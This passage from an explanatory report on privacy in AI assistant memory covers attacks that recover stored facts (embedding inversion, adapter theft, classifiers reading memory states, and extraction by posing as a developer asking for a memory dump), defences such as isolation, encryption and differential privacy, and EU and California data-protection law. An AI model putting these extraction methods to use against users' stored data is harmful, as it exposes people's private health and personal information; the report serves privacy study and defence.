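The health texts were requests such as questions about symptoms, not patient records, and their repetitive wording may have made them easier to recover. A stored memory such as "User is allergic to penicillin" is shorter and just as formulaic, so it could be at least as easy to recover. The researchers allowed only five rounds of correction, and an attacker who ran more might do better than these figures suggest. In the 2023 study that introduced the method, the best settings recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from embeddings made by an older model.

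Training the two models for OpenAI's embeddings took about 60 hours on five graphics processors. Newer attacks need less preparation. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) recovered the main meaning of texts without training a model for each kind of embedding. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), all known attacks that reconstruct text still need either access to the embedding model or some leaked texts with their embeddings. An attacker can easily get access to the model when a company sells it.

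Most memory systems store text with its embedding, so a thief can read the text directly. Inversion, which reconstructs text from its embedding, matters mainly when a provider sends embeddings to another company or keeps them after deleting the text.

An adapter contains no readable sentences, but a thief who also has the backbone can attach the adapter and ask the model questions. Many backbones are free to download, and nothing in the adapter file prevents this use. In Li's tests, models with a separate adapter for each user answered direct questions about the stored facts almost perfectly.

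An attacker may be able to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data, even if the model doesn't repeat it. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) reports fifteen such attacks on adapters for three language models. Under cautious training settings, the attacks reached an AUC of 0.775, meaning they ranked a text from the training data above an unseen text 77.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They worked better when the attacker could compare the adapted model with the original backbone. These adapters learned ordinary language tasks from large datasets, so the risk for an adapter trained on one person's chats could be higher or lower.

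Nobody appears to have published a similar test on a memory state like Metis's. The nearest evidence comes from Fu and colleagues, who studied models in which some layers carry a fixed-size state from one token to the next. One of these models comes from the Qwen3.5 family, which Metis builds on, and updates its state by a gated delta rule, as Metis does.

In an experiment with a small Granite model, an observer saw approximate values for only 0.15% of the numbers in the state and had to identify which of four possible private facts the user had given. After training on other people's states, the observer was right 69% of the time in one run and 83% in another, compared with 25% for guessing. Fu and colleagues also found that an observer could still infer private information after the conversation had moved on to public topics. In a further experiment, an unprivileged account inferred people's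 ages from the power use of the graphics processor running the model, though this required repeated requests and careful calibration.

These attacks choose from a short list of possible answers, which is easier than recovering an unknown fact. Metis also writes only the tokens it scores as important, so its state may reveal more or less than the states in this study. Its poor recall of exact facts is not evidence of privacy, because a classifier trained for the purpose might detect an allergy in the state even when the model fails to mention it.

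### Another user of the same service

An external store has to restrict every search to the right account, and Ding and colleagues warn that private memories can leak between users when nothing enforces this. A faulty search might add a few of another user's records to the prompt. With native memory, loading the wrong user's file would let the model draw on everything in that user's memory, and no text from it would appear in the prompt for anyone to notice.

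Some personalisation methods mix people's data on purpose. Per-Pcs and PriME build a new user's adapter partly from adapters trained on similar users, so it may contain information about those people. *PRISP* (Park, Kim and Moon, 2026) instead uses a hypernetwork to generate a starting adapter from a description of the task, then trains it further on only the new user's history.

With ten examples from each user, PRISP averaged 0.378 across six personalisation tasks, compared with 0.310 for Per-Pcs and 0.323 for PriME. In this test, at least, borrowing other people's adapters brought no advantage that would justify the risk. PRISP removes the risk from sharing, but the user's own adapter still encodes her history and is still worth stealing, so Park and colleagues go too far when they say that their method eliminates privacy risks.

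Shared weights are the worst choice as far as other users are concerned, because they leave the server no per-user file to keep apart.

### Isolation, encryption and on-device storage

Isolation by user is the usual way to prevent leaks between customers, and it can also work within an organisation. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a system that trains some adapters on raw records and others on records with the private details masked. For each request, the system picks an adapter, and someone without permission gets one that was not trained on those details. This should be more dependable than giving everyone the same adapter and instructing the model not to reveal them.

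Encryption protects stored files from a thief without the key, whether they contain sentences, embeddings or a memory state. But the model needs the decrypted contents to answer a question, so ordinary encryption doesn't keep them from the provider. Opal, one of the systems that Lin and colleagues review, processes external memories in a hardware enclave, a protected area that the host company can't read. It also disguises which records the enclave reads, because the pattern could suggest what the user is asking about. The user's device holds the main key.

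Less computationally demanding ways to disguise embeddings may not work. One proposal multiplies all the embeddings by a secret number. According to *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026), this has no effect in practice, because an attacker can rescale the embeddings to a standard length.

Keeping an adapter secret during training is difficult even with cryptography. Several protocols allow training on private data while revealing only certain intermediate values. *VeilTune* (2026) reports that the owner of the training data could use those values to copy the adapter under every protocol tested. Under one protocol, even a data owner who only observed the values got a copy that agreed with the original on 99.2% of examples in one test and 99.5% in another. The attack doesn't contradict the protocols' security proofs, which allow these values to be revealed. The data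 owner gains a usable copy of the adapter but no private text they didn't already have.

With external memory, a phone can store all the records and send a cloud model only the line about penicillin. Native memory has to be wherever the model runs, so the phone must either run the model or send the whole adapter or state. HomeLLaMA, a home assistant described by Lin and colleagues, keeps the user's profile on a local device and asks for approval before sending a disguised version of the current request to the cloud. Ten people took part in a 25-day trial of it.

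Federated training keeps conversations on users' devices and sends a server only the updates to an adapter. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and Xu, 2026) shows that the server may still be able to reconstruct training text from these updates.

### Filtering what goes in and what comes out

A filter can remove sensitive details before the software writes them to memory. MemPrivacy, another system in the survey by Lin and colleagues, replaces them with labelled placeholders on the user's device and keeps the list of real values there. This would stop the cloud provider from storing the word "penicillin". But a cloud model that sees only a placeholder for a drug can't tell that amoxicillin is in the same family, so the user might not get her warning. Storing a summary instead of the whole chat also leaves less to extract, but a good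 summary should still include an allergy.

With external memory, the software can apply another filter when it retrieves records. Lin and colleagues tested this on information that becomes sensitive when an agent joins separate records. Masking the values in the retrieved text reduced disclosure from 13.9% to 0%, but also reduced task completion from 20.2% to 5.2%. Removing only the clues that linked the records reduced disclosure to 5.6% and left task completion almost unchanged at 19.2%. Software can't remove individual details from native memory at the time of use, so filtering what goes in matters more.

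### Differential privacy for a memory with one user

Differential privacy limits what an observer can learn from a system's output by making the output partly random. A procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two stores *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set of outputs *O*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *O*]

A smaller ε means stronger protection. When ε is 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so one record can make an output at most 1.65 times as likely. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that the user had an allergy could become at most 62% sure after seeing the output.

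A fact rarely appears in only one record. By the group-privacy rule, a fact that appears in *k* records is protected only at *k*ε. Suppose the allergy appears in the March transcript, the extracted fact, a summary, the profile and an email from the pharmacy. If the procedure protects each record at ε = 0.5, it protects the allergy only at 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The factor is now e^2.5, or about 12, and the observer could go from 50% to 92% sure.

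Many systems use a looser version that adds a small allowance, δ, to the right-hand side of the inequality. For *k* records the allowance grows to δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((*k*−1)ε)). With a δ of one in a million for each of the five records, the allowance for the allergy is about 17 in a million. Each new read of the private store also weakens the guarantee by adding to the total ε, though reusing an output that is already protected does not increase it.

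Differential privacy often aims to hide whether a particular person's data was included. This makes sense for a model trained on a million people's chats, because removing one person should barely change it. The same goal doesn't suit a memory that serves only one user, because removing her data would leave it empty, and an assistant that behaved almost the same with and without that data would have learned nothing about her. The guarantee for such a memory has to cover something smaller, such as one fact or one week of chats.

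Even a guarantee for one fact causes problems when the assistant should act on that fact. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a user can't attend evening appointments. If the assistant never books one for her, the guarantee requires that it almost never book one for an otherwise identical user who is free in the evenings, because an evening booking would reveal that the user had no such restriction. Similarly, if the guarantee applied to its answer about amoxicillin, the assistant would have to say nearly the same thing whether or not the user was allergic. The guarantee is therefore useful for what outsiders see, such as requests to a shopping service, but the user herself should get the exact answer.

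Some evidence suggests that applying differential privacy when an agent reads from external memory can limit leaks. Lin and colleagues describe a test of DP-MemView, which takes this approach. An auditor tried to tell from the agent's behaviour which of two private histories the agent had.

| Method | Auditor's AUC (0.5 is guessing) | Usefulness on tasks that need memory |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only what the task requires | 0.832 | 0.524 |
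| Masking private values | 0.500 | 0.386 |
| DP-MemView, with ε limited to 2 | 0.490 | 0.506 |

DP-MemView hid the difference about as well as masking did and lost much less usefulness, though the test used invented data and only 16 fixed questions.

Accuracy falls steeply when the privacy guarantee has to cover more of a user's data. Lin and colleagues trained a simple model of users' preferences on 24 invented profiles, with a weak guarantee (ε = 16). When they extended the protection from one of a user's choices to 16, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 57.2%, not far above guessing. There is even less evidence for native memory. In the works they reviewed, every direct test of protecting one user's lasting memory used stored records rather than an adapter that keeps changing with its user.

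## What data-protection law requires of each kind of memory

A user in the European Union whose assistant has stored a record of her penicillin allergy can ask the company to show her the information, correct it or delete it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her these rights over her personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must answer her, normally within a month. For a consumer assistant, the controller is usually the provider. The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR, and California has a separate law with some of the same rights.

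The definition of personal data doesn't mention databases or models, so it can cover both external and native memory. In practice, the two differ greatly. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a law firm's guide to AI memory, observe that whatever an application saves typically sits in storage that staff can search. The duties of access, correction, deletion and security therefore apply to it much as they do to a customer database. Loomba and Leong contrast this storage with the opaque contents of a trained model, which is where native memory holds a fact such as a user's allergy.

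### Duties that apply before anyone asks

The most direct official treatment of agent memory so far is *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a joint note from July by the French data-protection authority (CNIL) and France's AI and Digital Council (CIANum). The note goes through the GDPR's principles and explains where agents make them hard to apply. It creates no new obligations, and a law firm's summary, Norton Rose Fulbright's *The French National Data Protection Authority and the AI and Digital Council* (2026), describes it as exploratory.

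*Purpose limitation* means that a company must collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and not reuse it in ways that don't fit them. Our user mentioned her allergy to get help with packing. Warning her later about amoxicillin probably fits a purpose such as personalising her answers, but showing her advertisements for allergy medicines probably doesn't. The CNIL and CIANum point out that agents do so many kinds of task that it is hard to say where a purpose ends. An external record can include a purpose label that software checks. A memory state or adapter affects every reply, so a provider would need a separate one for each purpose to limit use in the same way.

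*Minimisation* means keeping only what the purpose requires. Agents can draw on emails, browsing history and files, and the French note acknowledges that the need for all of it is not always easy to demonstrate. Metis uses a learned importance score to select what it writes to its state, but the score was not trained to measure legal necessity. A provider could filter information before it reaches Metis, but would then have to rely on the filter to remove unnecessary details.

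The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. A memory system that infers too much from this request concludes that the user is no longer allergic and uses that conclusion in later recommendations. In the penicillin example, the software might wrongly drop the allergy or keep repeating it after a negative test in October. The CNIL and CIANum add that when a system has several memories, outdated or contradictory information can spread from one agent to another. Scattered memories also make it harder to enforce *storage limitation*, the rule that a company may keep personal data only as long as the purpose requires.

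A drug allergy is health data, which Article 9 of the GDPR forbids companies to process unless an exception applies. For a consumer assistant the most likely exception is explicit consent, but someone who mentions an allergy while asking about packing has not obviously agreed to a lasting health record. The assistants that Jarin and colleagues audited stored health details from ordinary requests for help. A provider that did this in Europe would have to show when its users consented. Claude's default of leaving health topics out of memory fits Article 9 better.

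Finally, Article 25 requires *data protection by design*. A controller must build data-protection principles into a system when it chooses the technology, taking account of the cost, the risks and the state of the art. This duty affects the choice between native and external memory. A provider that picks a design from which it can't remove a single fact, such as an allergy, should be able to explain why a more manageable design wouldn't have worked. This is an inference, because no regulator appears to have applied Article 25 to native memory. But the UK's Information Commissioner's Office takes a similar position on bought-in systems. According to its *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems*, a company that buys an AI service poorly suited to people's rights still has the same obligations.

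### What the user can ask for

The right of access entitles the user to a copy of her data, which the Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2023 must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction. For an external record, the provider can send her the sentence about penicillin, say where it came from and list who has received it. A printout of her native memory state would be faithful but hardly intelligible. The provider could instead question the model about her and send her the answers, but these might include allergies she never had, since the adapters in Deng's test readily led a model to invent facts.

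Under the right to rectification, a person can have inaccurate data about them corrected. The ICO says that companies should make more effort the more accuracy matters. In its example, a mistake in a customer's address could cause a failed delivery if it is in the delivery record, but would barely affect a model used to find general patterns if it is in the training data. The company may not ignore a request in either case. A personal memory resembles the delivery record, because the assistant uses it to act for that one person.

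The ICO also says that a prediction is not inaccurate if the company intends it as a prediction and not as a statement of fact. "Possibly allergic to penicillin, inferred from a mention of a rash" might therefore be lawful where "allergic to penicillin" would be wrong. Software can label an external record as an inference in this way, but a learned memory has no obvious place for such a label.

The right to erasure applies in several situations, including when the controller no longer needs the data or when the user withdraws the consent on which the processing depends. It covers the information wherever it is stored, so deleting the visible memory entry is not enough if a summary or profile still mentions the allergy. The controller must also tell other recipients of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The French note gives the example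 of someone who deletes a sensitive file from a folder he shares with his agent. He may be unable to check whether the agent's memories still contain information from the file, and the agent may go on using it.

Portability is narrower. It covers only data that a person has "provided" under a contract or with consent, which the controller has to supply in a common machine-readable format. The ICO treats behaviour that a service observes as provided data, but not the results of further analysis. It adds that when a company prepares data for machine learning, the transformed version may no longer qualify, though the original still does. By that reasoning, the user can take her March chat to another assistant, but she probably can't demand the state or adapter that the provider made from it. If the provider discarded the chats after updating the state, she might have very little to take.

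These rights also belong to people who have never used the assistant. If a user says that her mother can't take penicillin, the mother can ask for access or erasure. The provider can use software to search an external store for mentions of the mother, but would struggle to find out whether a learned memory held anything about her.

### California's approach

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives residents rights to delete and correct the personal information that larger businesses hold about them. As Loomba and Leong note, the act expressly counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to profile someone, so it can cover an assistant's conclusions about a user just as it covers the user's own words.

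The right to delete is narrower than the right to correct. As the act words it, the right to delete covers information that the business collected *from* the consumer. That includes an allergy she stated plainly but may not include one that software inferred from her pharmacy emails, although she could still have a wrong inference corrected. Many companies will delete both kinds of information because separating them would be more trouble.

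California's AB 1008, an amendment passed in 2024 and in force since January 2025, specifies that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, such as AI systems that can output personal information. Because this definition depends on what a system can output, it avoids some of the European argument about what a set of weights contains. If an adapter lets a model output that a user is allergic to penicillin, the two together seem to fall within the definition. A shared model that outputs the fact only under an elaborate attack is a harder case. AB 1008 does not explain how a business should carry out a deletion request against a model, so it is still arguable whether blocking the output would be enough.

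### Do a model's weights contain personal data?

In Europe, the dispute began with models shared by all users. In July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection authority published a discussion paper arguing that a large language model stores no personal data. Training splits text into tokens, many of them fragments of words, and adjusts the weights to reflect how tokens relate to one another across the training set. On this view, the weights contain no record about a particular person, and a model that outputs someone's name and diagnosis generates them anew. Nor, on this view, is a token an identifier in the way that an IP address or a customer number is.

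In Hamburg's view, storing a model would not count as processing personal data, and nobody could require a company to correct or erase anything in the weights. The GDPR would still cover the training data, users' prompts and the model's replies.

Models can nevertheless repeat passages from their training data, which is hard to explain if they retain nothing about the people those passages mention. Hamburg's data-protection authority doubted that this made the weights personal data, since extraction attacks can take disproportionate effort. The effort required depends on the model and the attack, so it is a weak basis for a rule about all models.

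In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, to settle the matter. The Irish request noted that the authorities had no common position. The reply, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), rejects a blanket answer. Information about people may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and it can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

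- that someone could extract personal data about them directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data by querying it, whether deliberately or by accident.

The EDPB says this likelihood must be "insignificant". An authority has to consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the money and time required and the technology available. It should expect most models to need a thorough evaluation. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, interprets this as disagreement with the view that people's rights do not apply to the model itself. The CNIL (2025), announcing its own final recommendations on AI development, summarised the EDPB's opinion as a reminder that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data, because they can memorise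 it.

Whether a model is anonymous also affects the consequences of unlawful training. Suppose a provider unlawfully trained its shared model on the March chat. If the model still contains personal data, the EDPB says authorities should decide case by case whether the original breach makes the provider's later use of the model unlawful. A different company deploying the model should have checked how its developer obtained the data. But if the provider can show that the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation as such, and the earlier breach should not affect that operation. Providers of shared models therefore have a strong reason to argue that their models are anonymous.

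In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice accepted that the same information can be personal data for an organisation that can identify the people it concerns and anonymous for one that can't. An EU agency had collected people's comments and passed them to a consultancy with codes in place of names. The Court held that the agency had to tell the commenters about the consultancy even if the consultancy couldn't identify them, because the agency itself could when it collected the comments.

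The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply this ruling. They are a draft, with public consultation ending on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB proposes checking whether someone can isolate one person's record, link it with other data about the same person, or infer something about that person. If none of these is possible, the data is anonymous. Otherwise, the holder has to look more closely. The EDPB also warns that anonymous data can become identifiable as attacks improve and more data becomes available to combine with it. A set of shared weights could therefore pass the test when released and fail it later.

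### When the memory belongs to one account

Hamburg's argument is most plausible for weights that are trained on text from millions of people, are not filed under anyone's name, and are used to produce language in general. An adapter or memory state, by contrast, comes from one person's conversations, is stored by the provider under her account, and is meant to bring back information about her.

According to the EDPB's opinion, a model cannot be anonymous if it is designed to provide personal data about the people whose data it was trained on. One example is a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to mimic it. Another is any model designed to reply with personal data from its training when asked about a specific person. An adapter that a provider trains on a user's chats so that the model can recall her allergy seems to fit the second description.

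The general definition of personal data would apply to a Metis-style state or an adapter produced by a hypernetwork, because each would be a file of information about a customer. The opinion itself may well not cover them, since a provider could argue that it covers only models that result from *training* on personal data. A frozen model writes to a Metis-style state as the user chats, and a hypernetwork produces an adapter in a single pass, so neither is trained on the user's data. But falling outside the opinion wouldn't make these memories anonymous.

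That definition requires the information to relate to a person who is identified or identifiable. Under the draft guidelines, information can relate to someone through its content, purpose or effect. The provider uses an adapter's numbers to treat this user differently from others, which satisfies the purpose and effect tests even if nobody can read the numbers. According to the EDPB, the means someone might use to identify a person matter only if that person is not yet identified. The provider has already identified the user, because it has to know whose adapter to load.

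A user would still be identifiable if a random code replaced the account number. The EDPB takes identifying someone to mean distinguishing them from others in a way that allows different treatment, even without knowing their name. In one of its examples, an advertising company receives only pseudonyms made from the technical characteristics of people's devices. Those people are still identifiable to the company, because it uses the pseudonyms to profile them. A server does something similar when it loads each visitor's memory.

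The provider could also argue that the allergy may not be in the state, because Metis recalls exact facts poorly. But the EDPB's opinion covers data that someone could obtain from a model whether or not it is accurate, and Fu and colleagues' experiments suggest that a trained classifier can detect private facts in a similar kind of state. Poor recall is therefore a weak argument that the file as a whole is anonymous. It causes more difficulty for requests about single facts, because the user may be unable to show that the state contains her allergy and the provider may be unable to show that it doesn't.

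A memory file is more likely to count as anonymous once it leaves the provider. Suppose an independent research group receives thousands of memory states without account details and has no realistic way to link them to anyone. After *EDPS v SRB*, the states might be anonymous for the group while remaining personal data for the provider. The draft guidelines limit this. A cloud host working on the provider's behalf has to take the provider's perspective, so it can't claim that the files are anonymous. A contract forbidding re-identification can support technical safeguards but isn't equivalent to a legal prohibition. The holder may also have to consider what partners, colleagues or criminals could work out. If a state revealed a user's profession, town and rare diagnosis, someone who knows her could identify her.

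All users share RPMem's gate and Li's reasoning adapter. If a provider trained such components on real users' memories, whether they counted as personal data would depend on the EDPB's case-by-case test. The per-user files would still be personal data. That conclusion is a fairly safe inference, but no court or regulator appears to have ruled on an adapter or memory state of this kind.

### The proposed EU amendments

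In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, a summary of the package, lists a new definition of personal data among the amendments. Under that definition, whether information was personal data would have depended on whether the organisation holding it could identify the person.

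Member states resisted this change, and a compromise text of 21 May dropped it along with two of the Commission's three other main GDPR reforms, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The member states settled their negotiating position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds provisions on AI training, including safeguards under which companies could use sensitive data. The position also contains new wording on pseudonymisation, which makes data harder to link to a person, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

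None of this is law. When White reported on 22 October, the European Parliament had not agreed its own position, and the final negotiations could not start until it did. The outcome of the argument about the definition probably matters less for per-user memory than it might seem, because even under the Commission's version, a provider that keeps an adapter under a customer's account can identify the customer. The Commission's change would have helped outside recipients of such files, and possibly developers of shared models. The provisions on training could matter more, since they affect whether a provider may lawfully put conversations about drug allergies into shared weights.

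### Erasure by retraining, filtering or expiry

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gives the clearest official statement about erasing data from a model. It distinguishes models that contain personal data by design from those that leak it by accident. Its example of the first kind is the support vector machine, an older type of model that keeps a few of its training examples to classify new cases. A company using one can look those examples up to answer an access request, but may have to retrain or delete the model to correct or erase an example. This passage appears in the ICO's published guidance, although Jarin and colleagues describe it as draft guidance.

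In October 2019, the ICO took the view that deleting someone's training data does not require replacing the models trained on it, unless they contain that data or allow someone to infer it. If a model leaks personal data by accident, the company may be unable to tell whether an erasure request is justified unless the person supplies evidence. A user with her own adapter is in a stronger position, because the provider knows it made the adapter from her conversations.

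In responses summarised in the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, developers mainly argued that retraining a model to remove one person's influence would be impractical or technically unfeasible. They proposed handling correction and erasure in the application instead, particularly by filtering the model's output. The objection is serious for shared weights, since a provider can't retrain a frontier model each time someone withdraws consent. But a filter leaves the penicillin fact in the weights, so a rephrased prompt or an unfiltered copy of the model could still reveal it.

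The objection is much weaker for per-user memory. With a fast generator such as RPMem, a provider that had kept the chats could remove the remark about penicillin and quickly rebuild the adapter. It could also discard the adapter entirely. The ICO describes this as a last resort for a large model, but it is an ordinary operation on one person's adapter. If nobody had kept the text, however, discarding the adapter would also erase everything else the assistant had learned about the user, so it may not be a good answer to a request about one fact.

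To prevent the problem from building up, the CNIL and CIANum recommend that each agent have its own isolated memory, with no automatic access to the other agents' memories. Memories could be kept small, and their contents could expire after a set time or be replaced by newer information. The system could compare the agents' memories to check that they agree. For every task, the user should be able to see which personal data, agents and outside services were involved, and in what order.

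Some of these suggestions are hard to combine. A system can't compare isolated memories unless something has access to all of them. Expiry suits a hotel booking better than a drug allergy. In a small, fixed-size native state, new information does displace old, but it does so by a learned rule that neither the user nor the provider directly controls, so it would be hard to present this as a retention policy. According to JD Supra's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD) says more generally that both the working memory an agent uses for a task and its long-term memory may contain personal data and need appropriate controls.

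### When the provider may keep what the user deleted

The right to erasure has limits. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a controller may keep data that it needs to comply with EU or national law, to bring or defend legal claims, or for certain purposes of public health, research and free expression. It can also refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. The ICO says that a request doesn't become excessive merely because AI makes it harder to fulfil.

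A lawsuit can force a provider to keep data that a user has deleted, without the user's knowledge. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including logs of chats that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and the logs were potential evidence. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose agreements ruled out retention. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the data it had already set aside.

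An American order does not in itself meet the GDPR's exception for legal obligations, which refers to the law of the EU and its member states. A provider would more likely rely on the exception for legal claims, which covers only what the claims require. That could justify keeping a locked copy of the March chat for the lawyers, but not letting the assistant keep using the deleted allergy information in September. The provider therefore needs to be able to keep a record while withdrawing it from use, which is straightforward for text in a database.

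For native memory, the same separation would require the provider to archive the old state or adapter and give the user a new one without the fact. Preservation could also be difficult because every chat changes a memory state. A court that wanted to know what an assistant "remembered" on a certain day would need a snapshot from that day, and a provider that took regular snapshots would accumulate many more copies of the allergy. No court is known to have ordered such snapshots.

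### The penicillin fact in four kinds of memory

The table shows what would probably satisfy a request from an EU user, assuming no exception applies. The column for external records follows the GDPR fairly directly. The answers for memory states and adapters are inferences from the guidance on models and anonymisation, and those for shared weights depend on an unresolved dispute.

| Request | External record | Memory state | Adapter | Shared weights |
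|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Show me what you have" | The sentence, its source, its recipients and the derived copies | Any chats kept, plus a readable account of what the state makes the model say about her | As for a memory state | Her training text, if the provider can find it; the fact in the weights only if someone can extract it |
| "The test was negative, so correct it" | A corrected sentence, summary and profile entry | A new write and a check that the old fact no longer appears, or a state rebuilt from corrected chats | An adapter rebuilt from corrected text | Corrected training text; possibly retraining if the model repeats the error |
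| "Delete it" | Deletion of the sentence, the remark in the transcript and all derived copies | A state rebuilt without the remark, or a blank one | An adapter rebuilt without the remark, or none | Removal from the training text; retraining or deletion of the model if it contains the fact, though developers dispute that this is feasible |
| "Let me take it elsewhere" | The chat and the facts she stated, in a machine-readable file | The original chats; probably not the state | The original chats; probably not the adapter | Her own training text, if she provided it under consent or a contract; not the weights |
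| How settled the law is | Largely settled | Inference; no known ruling | Inference, but close to an example in the EDPB's opinion | Disputed; case by case |

In California, the answers about deletion and correction would be similar for a fact that she stated herself. AB 1008 makes the claim against an adapter somewhat stronger, because the model can plainly output the allergy with the adapter attached. Correction of a memory state is the least certain cell in the table. A new write may weaken the old fact without removing it, and no regulator has said how thoroughly the result would have to be checked.

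A provider that stores memory as states or adapters needs the original chats to respond well to almost any data-protection request. It needs them to give the user a readable copy, to rebuild the memory without a particular remark, and to let her move to another service. Yet the principles of data minimisation and storage limitation encourage the provider to delete transcripts once it has used them to build the memory. A provider that kept a short, correctable list of facts beside each adapter could delete most of the transcripts and still rebuild the adapter from the list. The external record would then be the legally important copy, even in a system whose memory is native.

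## Whether a fact can be deleted from an external store

A provider that keeps memory outside the model can, in principle, erase a fact completely. Every record of the penicillin allergy is in a file or database, where software can find and remove it. In practice, this depends on good lineage (records of where each copy came from), which few systems keep. In tests of existing memory systems, deletion usually left copies behind, and a model could often infer the deleted fact from records that never stated it.

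### Four operations called forgetting

People use the word "forgetting" for four different operations.

| Operation | What happens to "User is allergic to penicillin" | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | The assistant stops mentioning it | The record and all its copies |
| Lowering its rank | Searches return it less often | The record and all its copies |
| Deleting one record | The sentence goes | The transcript, summary, profile entry and other copies |
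| Deleting it with all derived copies | The sentence and everything made from the same remark go | Other records from which someone might infer the allergy |

Most research systems that forget do so by gradually lowering the rank of rarely used records, as MemState does, but Ding and colleagues point out that the right question can still retrieve them. According to the survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), *ScrapMem* similarly reduces the resolution of stored scrapbook pages as they age, while *Kumiho* keeps every old version of a memory for auditing and hides outdated ones from ordinary searches. Fading and hiding records can keep a store useful, but neither satisfies an erasure request. Fading is particularly bad for a record of a drug allergy, because a thief can still read it while the user is less likely to get a warning when she asks about amoxicillin.

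Deleting a single record is closer to what users expect, but it doesn't delete the copies derived from that record. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems, including Mem0, Zep and A-MEM. After a deletion, a correction or a change to one of the agent's tools, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items were still available to the agent.

### Secrets that survive in summaries

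In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how summarising affects both leaks and deletion. They planted three canaries in each of 500 chat histories from LongMemEval. A canary is an invented, unguessable fact used to test whether someone can recover it. Each one read "my private session token is", followed by a code such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829. There were about 5.6 billion possible codes, so a model that produced the right one must have found it in memory.

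The researchers stored the histories in three ways: as the user's own messages, as key facts extracted by a model, or as one sentence per session. They tried to get the codes by asking for them directly, by asking what the assistant remembered about the user, and by posing as a developer asking for a memory dump. The table shows how often they got a code verbatim and how often the assistant correctly answered ordinary questions about the user.

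| What the memory stored | Gemma 3 12B: codes extracted | Gemma 3 12B: correct answers | GPT-4o-mini: codes extracted | GPT-4o-mini: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages | 73% | 57% | 70% | 59% |
| Key facts | 29% | 52% | 28% | 54% |
| One sentence per session | 27% | 50% | 2% | 52% |

Storing key facts instead of the original messages reduced extraction by about 60% with both models and lowered accuracy by about five points. When the memory held the original messages, retrieving more of them increased both correct answers and extraction. With Gemma, going from one record to six raised correct answers from 46% to 66% and extraction from 47% to about 90%. With key facts, retrieving more records made almost no difference to extraction, because most of the codes were no longer in the memory.

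This protection probably doesn't extend to an allergy, which a good summary should keep. Chen and colleagues found that summarising mainly removed exact strings and hardly changed the model's recall of facts that could be reworded.

For the deletion test they used 50 histories and five modes. These are the results for Gemma with key facts:

| Mode | What the software did | Codes still recoverable |
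|---|---|---|
| No deletion | Nothing, as a control | 21% |
| Raw text only | Removed the code from the original messages | 21% |
| Raw text and new summaries | Also rewrote the affected summaries from the cleaned messages | 0% |
| Full purge | Removed the code from messages and summaries, and dropped records left empty | 0% |
| Tombstone | Replaced the code with a "redacted" marker in messages and summaries | 0% |

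GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same result, with 22% of codes recoverable after only the raw text was deleted. These figures are low because the summaries had kept only about a fifth of the codes, and deleting the raw text removed none of those. They therefore don't show that deletion worked 80% of the time. If a summary nearly always keeps an allergy, deleting only the raw text would nearly always fail to remove it.

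The sample of 50 is small, and the true figure for Gemma could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 26%. The secrets were also artificial. The software had the exact string to remove, whereas a real allergy may be worded in many ways. The researchers counted only word-for-word leaks and did not test what remained in embeddings or caches.

A secret code can still be recovered after every complete copy is gone. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested a case in which the code's three parts survived in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them. Three language models rebuilt the code in 62% to 99% of cases. When one part was missing, they never rebuilt the whole code, but they still revealed the other two parts. Agents that had never seen the code always failed, so the models weren't guessing. When the software used lineage to delete or rebuild everything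 derived from the original message, recovery fell to zero.

### Facts that follow from other records

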